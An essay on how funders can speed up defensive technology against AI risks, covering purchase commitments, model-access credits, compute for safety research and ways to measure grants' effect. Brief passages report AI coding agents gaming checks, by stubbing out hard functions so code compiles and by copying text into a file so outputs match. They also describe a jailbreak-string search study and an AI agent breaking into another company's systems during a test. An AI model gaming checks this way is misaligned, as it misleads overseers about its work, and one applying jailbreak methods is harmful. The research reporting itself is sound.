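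Governments could share the cost. The Institute for Progress wants BARDA, a US agency that funds medical countermeasures, to make purchase commitments for these antivirals. An earlier proposal, FAS's *Creating Advanced Market Commitments and Prizes for Pandemic Preparedness*, would combine vaccine AMCs with prizes for intermediate technical goals, so that developers could be paid before their first sale.

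### Are purchase commitments too slow for AI?

Vaccine AMCs took six years from the first proposal to the first doses. Britain's chip AMC is moving faster, but its hardware is expected to go live in early 2028, more than two years after the first announcement, according to DSIT's *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection*. IFP warns that data centres built over the next few years will contain most of the AI hardware of the future. If enclosures arrived after those data centres were built, owners might have to replace or modify millions of chips, and the specification would describe chips that nobody was buying any more.

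Some of this delay comes from having to persuade several donors and write a new contract each time. One government or a few companies could place a $60 million order much sooner, especially with standard contracts. The hardware will take time to develop however the funder pays for it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that checking compliance with agreements on data centres could become possible within a few years, given serious effort. This would require purpose-built devices in the data centres and a shared facility that both sides trust. A purchase commitment could give manufacturers a reason to prepare production while researchers are still testing prototypes. Some devices, such as meters that use power draw to indicate what kind of work the chips are doing, would attach to existing data centres, so they could still be useful if they arrived late.

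Lamps and respirators don't go out of date when a new AI model appears. Rapid AI progress may even help their makers, who can use better AI tools without asking a funder to approve a new research plan. Obsolescence is a much stronger objection to purchase commitments for cyber defence software, where a funder would do better to buy short subscriptions than to sign a long purchase contract.

A buyer of AI hardware will have to update the specification as chips and attacks change, but the more freely it can do so, the less manufacturers can rely on its promise to buy. One compromise is to fix the price, quantity and judge for the whole contract, and let the judge choose new attacks each year. If an enclosure that had passed failed a later test, its maker could have six months to repair the flaw before the buyers were allowed to stop ordering.

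## Subsidised AI access, computing power and start-up investment

Purchase commitments reward the companies that make defensive products. An AI company can also help defenders directly by letting them use its models free or at a discount, usually through credits that pay for a set amount of use at its normal prices. It may also give defenders access to a model before the public.

### Daybreak for Frontline Defenders

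Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for people who protect computer systems. OpenAI checks applicants before admitting them to one of two tiers. Daybreak Blue uses the company's ordinary models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red provides specialised models for more sensitive jobs. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced a $1 billion commitment on 3 September, when about 2,000 organisations and workspaces had access. The company wanted defenders to use the $1 billion within six months.

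OpenAI's $1 billion covers subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships. OpenAI hasn't explained how it divides the money among these or how it values the partnerships. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes the billion as credit against OpenAI's own products, so a water company can't spend it on a new firewall or a salary. The OpenAI Foundation, a separate body, pledged its own $1 billion in grants in March, as Fortune (2026) reported.

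American water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and volunteers who maintain open-source software have priority for OpenAI's Daybreak access credits. They apply through the form *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, but applying doesn't guarantee eligibility or funding. According to The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment*, OpenAI had not yet defined who from independent open-source projects would qualify.

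Halfway through the six months, OpenAI does not appear to have published how much credit anyone has used. It has started a pilot with MS-ISAC, a centre that shares security information among American public bodies. The pilot provides six months of access and training, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many participants it has. More than 35 security products and services now include Daybreak's models. OpenAI also offered access to Ukraine's government in September, but didn't link that offer to the $1 billion.

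Spending the $1 billion within six months would require very high demand. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). At an average price of $25 per million, those tokens would cost $7.5 million. About 22 users would need to use that much every month to spend the full amount on time.

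The intended recipients are much smaller. Geller (2026) reports in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* that rural water suppliers usually have no security experts. Many local governments have fewer than five security staff, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). A model can list the weaknesses in a pumping station's software, but somebody who knows the station has to decide which ones matter and whether a fix might stop the pumps.

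The Water Watch Center, which Geller describes, pays security firms to monitor rural water systems for intruders and advise their operators. It had reached 26 states by November 2026. For a supplier with no security staff, this help is probably worth more than a large credit. OpenAI accepts that access is of little use without training and support. Before the $1 billion pledge, it had offered states and water suppliers up to $1 million of credits and help after a series of attacks. OpenAI says the teams found and fixed weaknesses while the water kept running. This result is more encouraging than any yet made public from the larger scheme.

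### What a credit costs the giver

A company that gives away $1,000 of credits does not lose $1,000 unless the recipient would otherwise have paid full price. If the recipient would have bought nothing, the company loses only the cost of running the model. Let L be the list value of the credits, u the share that recipients use, m the cost of serving each dollar's worth of use, and d the share of use that they would otherwise have bought. The scheme costs the company

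L × u × (m + d × (1 − m))

Suppose an AI company grants $1 billion in credits and recipients use 60 percent of them. If each dollar's worth costs 30 cents to serve, and recipients would have paid for a fifth of what they used anyway, the company gives up $264 million. These figures are illustrative, because AI companies don't publish serving costs for individual models. If chips are scarce, the cost is higher, since the company could have sold the same computing time to someone else.

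List prices can also overstate how much credits save a recipient. OpenAI offers Daybreak Blue to verified government bodies at half price, so a city that uses $100,000 of credits, counted at full price, saves at most $50,000.

So adding $1 billion of credits to $1 billion of grants is misleading, because they are different kinds of money. However, the low cost to the giver can make credits more efficient than cash. If a credit worth $100 to a hospital costs OpenAI $30, giving the credit is more efficient than giving $30 in cash, provided the hospital can use it.

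### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026, after its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview proved unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company offered the model to large technology companies, a bank and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software, and promised up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). In June it added about 150 organizations, including power, water and health care providers, but declined to name them, according to Quartz (2026).

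Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found using a previous Claude model on an earlier version.

Fixing open-source software has gone much more slowly. Anthropic uses Claude to scan the code, pays outside security firms to check many of the findings, and reports flaws to the maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the totals in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

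| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that patching rate, clearing the November backlog would take nearly four years even if no more reports arrived. The backlog includes some flaws that maintainers will decide not to fix, and Anthropic may not know of every patch. Even so, several maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

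The outside firms have judged 94 percent of the findings they reviewed to be real, but they have reviewed only about a sixth of the nearly 38,000 findings. Maintainers tend to rate the flaws as less severe than Claude does. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared flaws that both had rated. Claude put 91.5 percent of them in the two most serious categories, while maintainers put 51.3 percent there. Garrity also found only 202 fixes in Anthropic's detailed public ledger, compared with 421 on its dashboard. His employer sells information about software flaws, but anyone can check his count against the ledger.

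The $4 million in donations looks small beside these numbers. It would pay 16 reviewers $250,000 each for a year, while $100 million in credits helps people find more flaws that need review. Anthropic also pays the outside firms, and it promised in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them.

OpenAI's Patch the Planet scheme supplies some of the missing labour. Engineers from Trail of Bits, the runner-up in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, work with open-source projects. They submit proposed fixes with their bug reports and are available to explain and test each patch. Maintainers had accepted only a small number of patches when the scheme was announced in June; Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 37 across the first 19 projects.

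### Rosalind Biodefense

In biology, permission to use a model may matter more than its price. A model that can help design a vaccine may also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, so AI companies restrict what the public can ask. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers vetted groups free use of GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, and also gives access to selected government and allied partners.

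One of the first users, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, screens orders for synthetic DNA. Many screening systems compare orders with a list of known dangerous sequences, so they might miss a newly designed one. Fourth Eon instead tries to predict what the DNA would do. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, is examining whether AI can help it choose promising medical countermeasures. CEPI, an international body that funds vaccines for epidemics, also has access.

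OpenAI has not published the number of users of its *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, the value of the access or any results. The program is open to people who already have an application as well as those starting one, so early successes may owe more to the applicants' previous work than to the model. Researchers might use GPT-Rosalind to find a candidate drug in an afternoon, but a laboratory would still have to make and test it, which is slow.

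### How long a head start lasts

Early access gives defenders an advantage only until attackers can use an equally good model. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports fears that rapid progress in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, will bring AI-enabled attacks sooner than expected.

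Suppose a defender with a six-month head start finds a flaw on the first day. A reviewer takes two months to reach it, the maintainer needs two weeks to write a patch, and the average user takes six months to install it. This takes about eight and a half months in total, so the head start ends while most users are still exposed. Publishing the patch can also help attackers, who compare the old and new code to find the flaw and then look for machines that still have it.

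Flaws that defenders fix during the head start stay fixed. If Mozilla fixes a flaw in April, attackers can't use a rival model released in December to exploit it in an updated browser. The head start is therefore most valuable to organizations that can repair their own code and send updates automatically, and least valuable to a water supplier with twenty-year-old equipment.

### Protection or marketing?

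These schemes are also publicity for the companies that run them. The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic had withheld the details needed to check its results. He also disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other companies' models. Mozilla's results don't settle this, since they compare two Anthropic models.

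OpenAI's timing raises the same suspicion. It announced the $1 billion on the day it launched GPT-6 Astra, which it rates Critical for cyber capability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) adds that an OpenAI agent had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. A town that relies on free credits for routine security work may also become a paying customer when they run out.

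Both companies reply that powerful models are coming whatever any one developer does, and that defenders should have them first. Anthropic also kept Mythos Preview from general release because it had no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Their argument is a good reason to share a model with defenders once it exists, but a weaker reason to build it, because each company's progress adds to the pressure on the others to hurry.

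The Firefox repairs protect people regardless of Anthropic's motive. A company could show that protection was its main aim by publishing how many credits defenders used and how many repairs reached systems in use. It could also let recipients spend part of the money on a rival's model or on an engineer, which would be an expensive way to get publicity.

### Computing power for safety research

Free use of a finished model is enough for a town's security team, but many safety researchers need direct access to chips. A researcher studying deception may want to train a model to deceive, change its internal workings and observe the effect. A company's ordinary online service doesn't allow this. Using 64 advanced chips for 30 days at $2.50 per chip-hour costs about $115,000, more than most universities pay a doctoral student in a year.

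The Center for AI Safety lends researchers time on a computing cluster that began with 256 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used it for many of the experiments in a study of jailbreaks. Their program searched for strings of odd-looking text that, when added to a forbidden request, made small open models answer it. The same strings often worked on commercial chatbots whose internal calculations the researchers couldn't inspect. The search needed access to those calculations, so credits to use the commercial chatbots could not have replaced the chips.

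Governments give researchers access to larger computers. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024, combining public supercomputers with contributions from companies. Its first call for projects focused on safe and trustworthy AI, and 35 projects received computing time that May, though some were on medicine and the environment. In Britain, Amazon Web Services offered the Alignment Project's grantees up to £5 million in cloud credits. Such credits suit academics better than small water suppliers, because academics already have the skills to use them.

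AI companies also give outside researchers free use of their models. Anthropic, for example, is using its External Researcher Access Program to support new tests of AI systems. Such access works well for measuring a model's behaviour from the outside. But it leaves critics dependent on the company, whereas researchers with public computing time can study any open model.

A promise of computing power is hard to verify, even from inside a company. In 2023 OpenAI pledged computing power for alignment research, but within a year it disbanded the team responsible for that work. Jan Leike, who had helped lead the team, said as he left that it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Public bodies that give out computing time normally record who used it and for how long, and a company could publish the same records.

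### Investing in companies that sell protection

An investor, unlike a grant-maker, receives a share of the company it funds. If a foundation expects to recover 60 cents of every dollar it invests, a $1 million investment has an expected net cost of $400,000. For the same net cost, the foundation could support two and a half times as much work as with grants, but only in companies that can find customers.

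Cyber defence is the easiest to sell, because a bank that is hacked loses its own money. AI developers buy tests of their models, and businesses that use AI agents buy tools to monitor them. DNA manufacturers may pay for screening, especially if the law requires it. A theory of how to align superhuman AI has no obvious customer. Treaty verification would be bought mainly by governments, and they have not yet signed a treaty that requires it.

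Some of these companies have raised far more than a typical safety grant. Irregular, which tests AI models' hacking abilities for their developers, announced $80 million in funding in September 2025. Goodfire, which works on interpretability, raised $50 million in April 2025, partly from Anthropic, and another $150 million in February 2026. These sums reflect what investors hope to earn and are not evidence that either company has made AI safer.

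Ordinary venture capital also misses useful companies that will never be very large. Suppose a fund invests $1 million in each of 20 start-ups and wants to turn its $20 million into $60 million. If one company provides the whole return and the fund owns 5 percent of it at the end, that company has to be worth $1.2 billion. A 5 percent stake in a sound DNA-screening business worth $50 million would return only $2.5 million, so the fund might not invest.

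Specialist investors try to fill this gap and to find founders, whom some grant-makers consider scarcer than money. Halcyon Futures, an American non-profit, supports people starting organizations in AI safety and security with grants or investments. Entrepreneur First, a London-based investor that backs people before they have a company, started a programme for defensive technology in 2024. It helps participants find a co-founder and test an idea, which costs much less than investing $5 million before learning that nobody wants the product. Both efforts are too recent to show whether their companies will last or how much risk they will remove. Measuring success by companies founded or money raised would favour the products that are easiest to sell, whether or not they reduce risk.

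A company's purpose can also change as it grows. A start-up might develop a tool to detect deception in AI models, then find that developers will pay ten times as much for the same tool if it makes their models more useful. Its employees hold shares and its investors expect growth, so it would struggle to turn down the money. Anthropic is the largest example of this dilemma. Its founders left OpenAI partly over safety concerns. It has since done a great deal of safety research, but it also built the model whose hacking ability made Glasswing necessary.

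Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to balance profit against a stated purpose but not to put the purpose first. A philanthropic investor in a start-up could ask for something more specific, such as the right to release a safety tool as open source if the company stops developing it. ARIA has a similar right over software that its teams fail to sell or deploy. Commercial investors may dislike such a condition, so the philanthropic investor would have to negotiate it in the first round, when the company most needs the money.

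## Would it have happened anyway, and does it also speed up risky AI?

A team can deliver exactly the tool it promised and still make no difference, because somebody else would have released a similar one that month anyway. Additionality is the difference between what happened with the funding and what would have happened without it. Most protective technologies will probably arrive eventually, so the natural unit is months. The gain from funding, before subtracting its cost, is

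G = (T₀ − T₁) × v − H

where T₀ is the number of months until the technology would arrive without the funding, T₁ is the number with it, v is the value of having the technology for one month, and H is the harm from capability spillover, the extent to which work funded for safety also makes AI systems more powerful.

Suppose a $3 million grant pays for a tool that will prevent $1 million of damage a month, with no spillover.

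| | Wait without the grant | Wait with the grant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress changes nothing | 24 months | 12 months | $12m |
| AI progress helps everyone except the grantee | 12 months | 12 months | $0 |
| AI progress helps everyone equally | 12 months | 6 months | $6m |

ARIA cancelled its machine-learning award because it feared the situation in the second row. In the third row, the grantee can also use the better AI, so the grant keeps part of its value.

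A funder has to guess T₀. If it thinks T₀ is equally likely to be 12 or 24 months, and the grantee needs 12 months, the expected gain is $6 million, still twice the cost of the grant. The value of a month of protection also changes over time, and is highest when attackers have a powerful new model and defenders have not yet caught up.

Some devices, such as those for checking compliance with a treaty that no state has signed, might never exist without a funder. Even then, if new chips make a device obsolete after three years, the funding has provided at most three years of use.

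### How fast the baseline moves

METR measures AI progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. For its largely software-based tasks, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Over a two-year programme, that would multiply it by

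2^(24/3.6) ≈ 100

The best public models now reach about 27 hours on METR's harder tasks. If the trend continued for two years, that figure would grow about a hundredfold to 2,700 hours, well over a year of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but a funder that assumes AI will stay at today's level for two years is also making a bold assumption. Over one of ARIA's eight-week cycles, the same trend gives an increase of only about 40 percent.

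The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version. A shift of that size would still put the two-year change between about 65-fold and 170-fold. The task lengths were much less certain, and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

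A more serious doubt is whether these tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, it finds that the extrapolated lengths are 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google, and that the gap is growing. This should make a funder slower to assume that a benchmark result will soon become a working security tool.

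Progress is also uneven across subjects. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So T₀ is probably falling fastest for code and proofs, and more slowly for the parts of alignment research that depend on judgment. Even with better software, a clinical trial of far-UVC lamps has to wait for people to catch infections.

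Outside funders also can't see the latest progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase, it reports (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build better AI). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A foundation deciding on a two-year grant may therefore be funding work that a model it doesn't know about could do anyway. Asking the companies privately what they expect to build would help, though they have reasons to answer selectively.

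### The falling cost of rewriting code

The baseline can shift quickly, as it has for moving old software into memory-safe languages. Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, consisted of 535,496 lines in the language Zig. Its creator expected that translating them into Rust would take a small team a full year. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did it in 11 days in May 2026 with Anthropic's Claude. GitHub then moved the software behind its Copilot coding agent to Rust, which would once have taken a team a year or two, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). Toub, the engineer who led that move, thinks a rewrite of this size would have taken too many resources before AI agents (*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, 2026).

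| | Bun | GitHub Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | About 14½ weeks |
| Size | 535,496 lines of old code | Over 800,000 lines of new code |
| AI cost | $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| AI cost per line | 31 cents | 15 cents |
| AI cost of 100 million lines at that rate | $31m | $15m |

The Bun cost is Sumner's figure, cited in Lockwood's sceptical account, *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (2026). The two rates differ partly because Bun's is per line of old code and GitHub's is per line of new code. Sumner's change added more than a million lines, so his cost per added line was about 16 cents, close to GitHub's.

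The Great Refactor's goal of 100 million lines would therefore require roughly $15 million to $31 million of AI, not counting human labour and checking. GitHub's lead engineer spent about three weeks of his time. At that rate, 100 million lines would take about seven engineer-years, or less than $2 million at $250,000 a year. But *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) points out that his teammates also built connections to other software and reviewed the work, and no human read all 800,000 lines. Paying people to read all 100 million lines, at 1,000 a day each, would cost about $100 million, several times the AI bill.

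#### Why critical libraries may cost more

Sumner had a test suite with a million assertions about the program's behaviour. It was written in TypeScript, so it worked on both the old version and the new one. Two other instances of Claude reviewed every line, and Sumner corrected the process when it went wrong, such as when the agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones to get code to compile. Many old open-source libraries have far fewer tests, so a funder would first have to pay someone to write more.

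Tests can also give false confidence. Anthropic moved its main service for customer access to Claude from Python to Rust, and Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week, according to Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026). Checking it took months. Smith (2026) reports in *Developer Weekly Briefing* that in April the new version passed 98 percent of its tests but handled only about a quarter of real inputs the same way as the old one. Engineers ran live requests through both versions, and teams of agents tracked down the differences until 99.6 percent of inputs matched in August. One agent had made the outputs agree by copying missing text into a file instead of fetching it from the proper service.

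Anthropic could do this because it saw its own traffic. A volunteer who maintains an image library doesn't see the pictures that millions of programs feed into it, and privacy rules may prevent those programs' owners from sharing them. The library may also have to run on old processors, or take the same time on every input so that an attacker can't work out a secret key from how long it runs. A mistake would reach every program that uses the library.

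Translation also doesn't deliver all the protection at once. Sumner copied the old design closely and postponed reducing "unsafe" Rust, which the compiler doesn't fully check. Lockwood observed that by 27 July Bun had gone 11 weeks without a release, while its automated assistant had nearly 2,500 proposed changes waiting. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so the company had an interest in presenting the rewrite as a success. It may well be one, but a funder should pay for a tested release that people use rather than for completing the translation.

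Bun, GitHub and Anthropic all rewrote code that they owned and wanted to improve, and no philanthropist had to pay them. The price of translating shared libraries has fallen just as far, but the reason nobody pays for it remains. A funder could put most of its money into tests, review and maintenance, which will stay useful when translation gets cheaper. It could also wait. If the AI bill were $15 million today and would halve in a year, waiting would save $7.5 million, but it would lose more than it saved if the safer libraries prevented more than $625,000 of damage a month.

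### When safety work makes AI more powerful

A small spillover can cancel a grant's benefit. Suppose the research behind the grant that brought a tool forward by a year and prevented $12 million of damage also brings dangerous AI forward. If each day of lost preparation costs society $5 million, a shift of 2.4 days is enough to wipe out the benefit, and no study could detect so small a change.

Funders can reply that their share of AI research is tiny. If companies spend $200 billion a year on capabilities, and progress is proportional to spending, $3 million of pure capability research brings progress forward by about eight minutes. If each day of acceleration does $5 million of harm, those eight minutes do about $27,000 of harm. The calculation fails if a low-budget idea speeds up progress far more than its share of spending implies, and critics of safety research can point to an example.

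#### The dispute over human feedback

Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017. They wanted to train AI on goals that people can recognize but can't write down as a formula. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. ChatGPT, released that November, also used the method. Critics such as Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, argued that the method had made ChatGPT possible and so helped set off a rush of investment and competition.

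Christiano defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that companies could have achieved nearly as much by training models to imitate good answers, and that others would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He also thought researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study how it fails and build better ones.

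The claim that others would have done the research anyway weakens the cases for and against it equally. If the method would have appeared a year later regardless, its inventors can take credit for at most a year of better-behaved models. Christiano's point about learning from failures is stronger, because it depends on safety researchers having done the work themselves. How much they learned in those extra months, and whether it was worth speeding up the race, is a matter of judgment.

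#### Proof tools as training material

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme raises the same question in advance, because Dalrymple wants AI companies to train better models on its open-source proof tools. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can score each attempt, and a proof checker can do this while being unusually hard to cheat. ARIA quotes Dalrymple as calling such training a "win-win", since models that are better at proofs will also make the tools more valuable.

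This spillover is intended, so its harm depends on what else those models learn. Practice at proving programs correct might also make a model better at finding flaws, because a failed proof often points to one. The practice might also improve the model's reasoning in general.

The best reply is that AI companies already train on huge amounts of code, mathematics and proofs, so ARIA's tools may add little to general ability while adding a lot to verification. Openness also has a protective purpose, since it allows scrutiny, which Ammann gives as one reason for it. He also says that applications can keep sensitive components private. ARIA could also hold back its collection of solved examples, probably the most useful part for training, until defenders have installed the software those examples concern. But defenders would then wait longer for models that are good at proofs.

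The release looks like a reasonable risk, and ARIA could test part of that judgment. It could train two copies of an open model, one with the toolkit's tasks and one without, and compare them on verification, hacking and general reasoning. A large gain in verification with little change in hacking would support Dalrymple's view. ARIA doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

#### Trying to measure it

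In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues made one of the few attempts to measure the overlap between safety and general ability. They combined dozens of models' scores on ordinary ability tests into a single capability score per model, then checked how closely safety test scores followed it. Several popular safety tests, including one of truthfulness, largely tracked general ability, so a company could improve its results on them just by building a more powerful model.

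A funder can use this to avoid paying for progress that would come anyway. It helps less with judging spillover, because a correlation across models doesn't show whether a particular piece of safety research made them more capable. Finding that out takes an experiment like the one with two copies of a model, or a later history of who used the research and for what.

### How a funder could find out what it changed

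The usual evidence that grants work is a list of what grantees achieved, which can badly overstate what the grants caused. Suppose 80 percent of funded projects finish within two years. If a grant costs $500,000, each finished project seems to cost $625,000. But suppose 50 percent of equally good rejected projects also finish in that time, with other funding. The grants then caused only 30 more projects in every hundred to finish, at a cost of about $1.7 million each. A funder could learn a good deal about this just by telephoning rejected applicants two years later.

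Comparing funded projects with rejected ones is fair only if the two groups were equally good, which a lottery ensures on average. Reviewers fund the clearly excellent proposals, reject the clearly bad ones and draw lots among those they can't tell apart. The Swiss National Science Foundation and New Zealand's Health Research Council have both used lotteries for some grants. Applicants may dislike losing to chance, but ordinary decisions between such closely matched proposals also depend partly on chance.

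Random allocation can also reveal effects that fade. In a trial around Manchester, the British innovation charity Nesta used a lottery to give small firms 150 vouchers of £4,000 each to spend on creative services such as design. The winners were innovating more than the losers after six months, but the difference had disappeared after a year, so the scheme would have looked like a success if the evaluation had stopped at six months.

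Where a funder has already ranked its applicants, researchers can compare those on either side of the cut-off, as they could for the ELK contest. Studies of science and innovation grants that did this have reached quite different answers:

- Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011), studied applications to the US National Institutes of Health. A grant of about $1.7 million led to only one extra publication over five years, an increase of 7 percent, probably because many losing applicants found money elsewhere.
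- Sabrina Howell, in *Financing Innovation* (2017), studied US Department of Energy grants to small firms. A first award of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, apparently because it paid for a prototype. The larger second awards did much less.
- Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, in *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (2018), followed young Dutch researchers. Those just above the line received more than twice as much research money over the next eight years as those just below it, partly because the losers applied less often.

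The American results suggest that a grant makes the most difference when the applicant has no other source of money, which favours funding new organizations over established laboratories. The Dutch result is a reason not to judge grants only by how well the winners' careers go, because winners may attract further grants that would otherwise have gone to equally good colleagues, in which case the field as a whole gains nothing.

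No AI safety funder appears to have published a lottery or a cut-off study. One obstacle is the small number of projects. A study needs about 64 projects in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a moderate effect (half a standard deviation). The Alignment Project funded 60 of its 101 full proposals, and perhaps 20 of the 101 were close to the cut-off. Several funders would have to pool their borderline cases over a few years. They would also need an outcome measure that suits the work, such as the date a tool came into use or whether a researcher was still in the field three years later.

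Forecasts are cheaper, and a funder can start collecting them with the next grant. Before deciding, the funder can ask several people, including some with no stake in the decision, when the tool will exist if the project gets the money and when something equally good will exist if it doesn't. The difference between the two dates is their estimate of T₀ − T₁. Open Philanthropy's staff have long recorded predictions about their grants, and in 2022 it published a review of more than 700 that had come due. The staff were fairly well calibrated but overconfident when they thought something almost certain. Those predictions were mostly about what would happen after a grant, so they couldn't show what would have happened without one.

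A funder can never observe both when a project would deliver with its grant and when the same technology would arrive without it. It can observe the first date for projects it funds and the second for projects it rejects. If it chose among borderline applications by lottery, the funded and rejected projects in that group would be comparable. Forecasters who proved reliable on the rejected projects would then deserve more trust when they predict that AI companies are about to build something themselves.

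## Which instrument suits which technology

A funder that knows a technology is worth speeding up still has to decide how to pay for it. Five questions settle most of the choice:

- Can the funder specify success in advance and test for it?
- Does the funder know who could do the work?
- Will anyone buy the result?
- How much must a team spend before its first result?
- How fast is the target moving?

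Economists who study vaccines and clean energy ask versions of most of these questions. How quickly the target changes matters more in AI than in either field.

### What economists say about the choice

The economist Heidi Williams, in *Innovation inducement prizes*, finds wide agreement that prizes don't suit basic research, because nobody can describe its results beforehand. Grants also encourage researchers to share early findings, which prize competitors may keep secret.

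A sponsor that can write a specification may still ask for too much. In 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia. The test had to be 99 percent accurate, cost under 25 cents and give immediate results that a health worker with a primary education and two hours' training could read. Nobody claimed the money, although a larger prize might have drawn more attempts.

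Market Shaping Accelerator's *Market Shaping Resources* recommends pull funding when a funder knows what it needs but not who should develop it or how. *Market Shaping to Combat Climate Change* (Arnesen and Glennerster, 2024) makes a similar case for problems such as carbon removal, which have many possible solutions, most of them likely to fail. *The Case for More Pull Financing* (Dissanayake and Camps Adrogué, 2023) goes further and recommends pull funding for poorly understood problems. The apparent conflict with Williams disappears when a funder can test an outcome without knowing the method, which is often possible. For example, a funder can measure how much carbon a machine removes without knowing how it works. The advice in these sources doesn't carry over to most alignment research, because nobody can yet measure, for instance, whether an AI system is honest.

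The number of capable teams also matters. *Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation* (Sayed and Snyder, 2026, preliminary draft) models a funder that can't see each team's costs or chance of success. Suppose two teams each need $10 million, and one has a one-in-four chance of success while the other has a one-in-twenty chance.

| Offer | Who tries | Chance of at least one success | Average cost to the funder |
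|---|---|---|---|
| $10m grant to each team | Both | 29% | $20m |
| $40m for each success | The stronger team | 25% | $10m |
| $200m for each success | Both | 29% | $60m |

The $40 million reward saves money by keeping the weak team out. But if the funder wants both teams to try, grants cost a third as much as rewards, because a reward large enough to attract the weak team overpays the strong one. Sayed and Snyder find that grants alone are better than rewards alone when few teams exist or the funder needs a high chance of success, while rewards alone are better when many teams could try. Combining the two is often cheaper than using either alone, and the cheapest offer almost always includes some reward.

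The model assumes that teams spend their grants honestly and can afford to wait for rewards, but real funders can't count on either. Sayed and Snyder cite a $60 million American aid programme for a malaria vaccine that suffered from theft and diverted funds.

A technology that passes every test may still find no users. In 1992 a group of electricity companies offered $30 million for an efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on technical grounds, but most of the money depended on selling 250,000 refrigerators by 1997, and Whirlpool sold too few to ever collect the prize. Kremer and Williams (2010), in *Incentivizing Innovation*, favour market tests like this one because prizes have mostly rewarded demonstrations rather than products people can use at scale.

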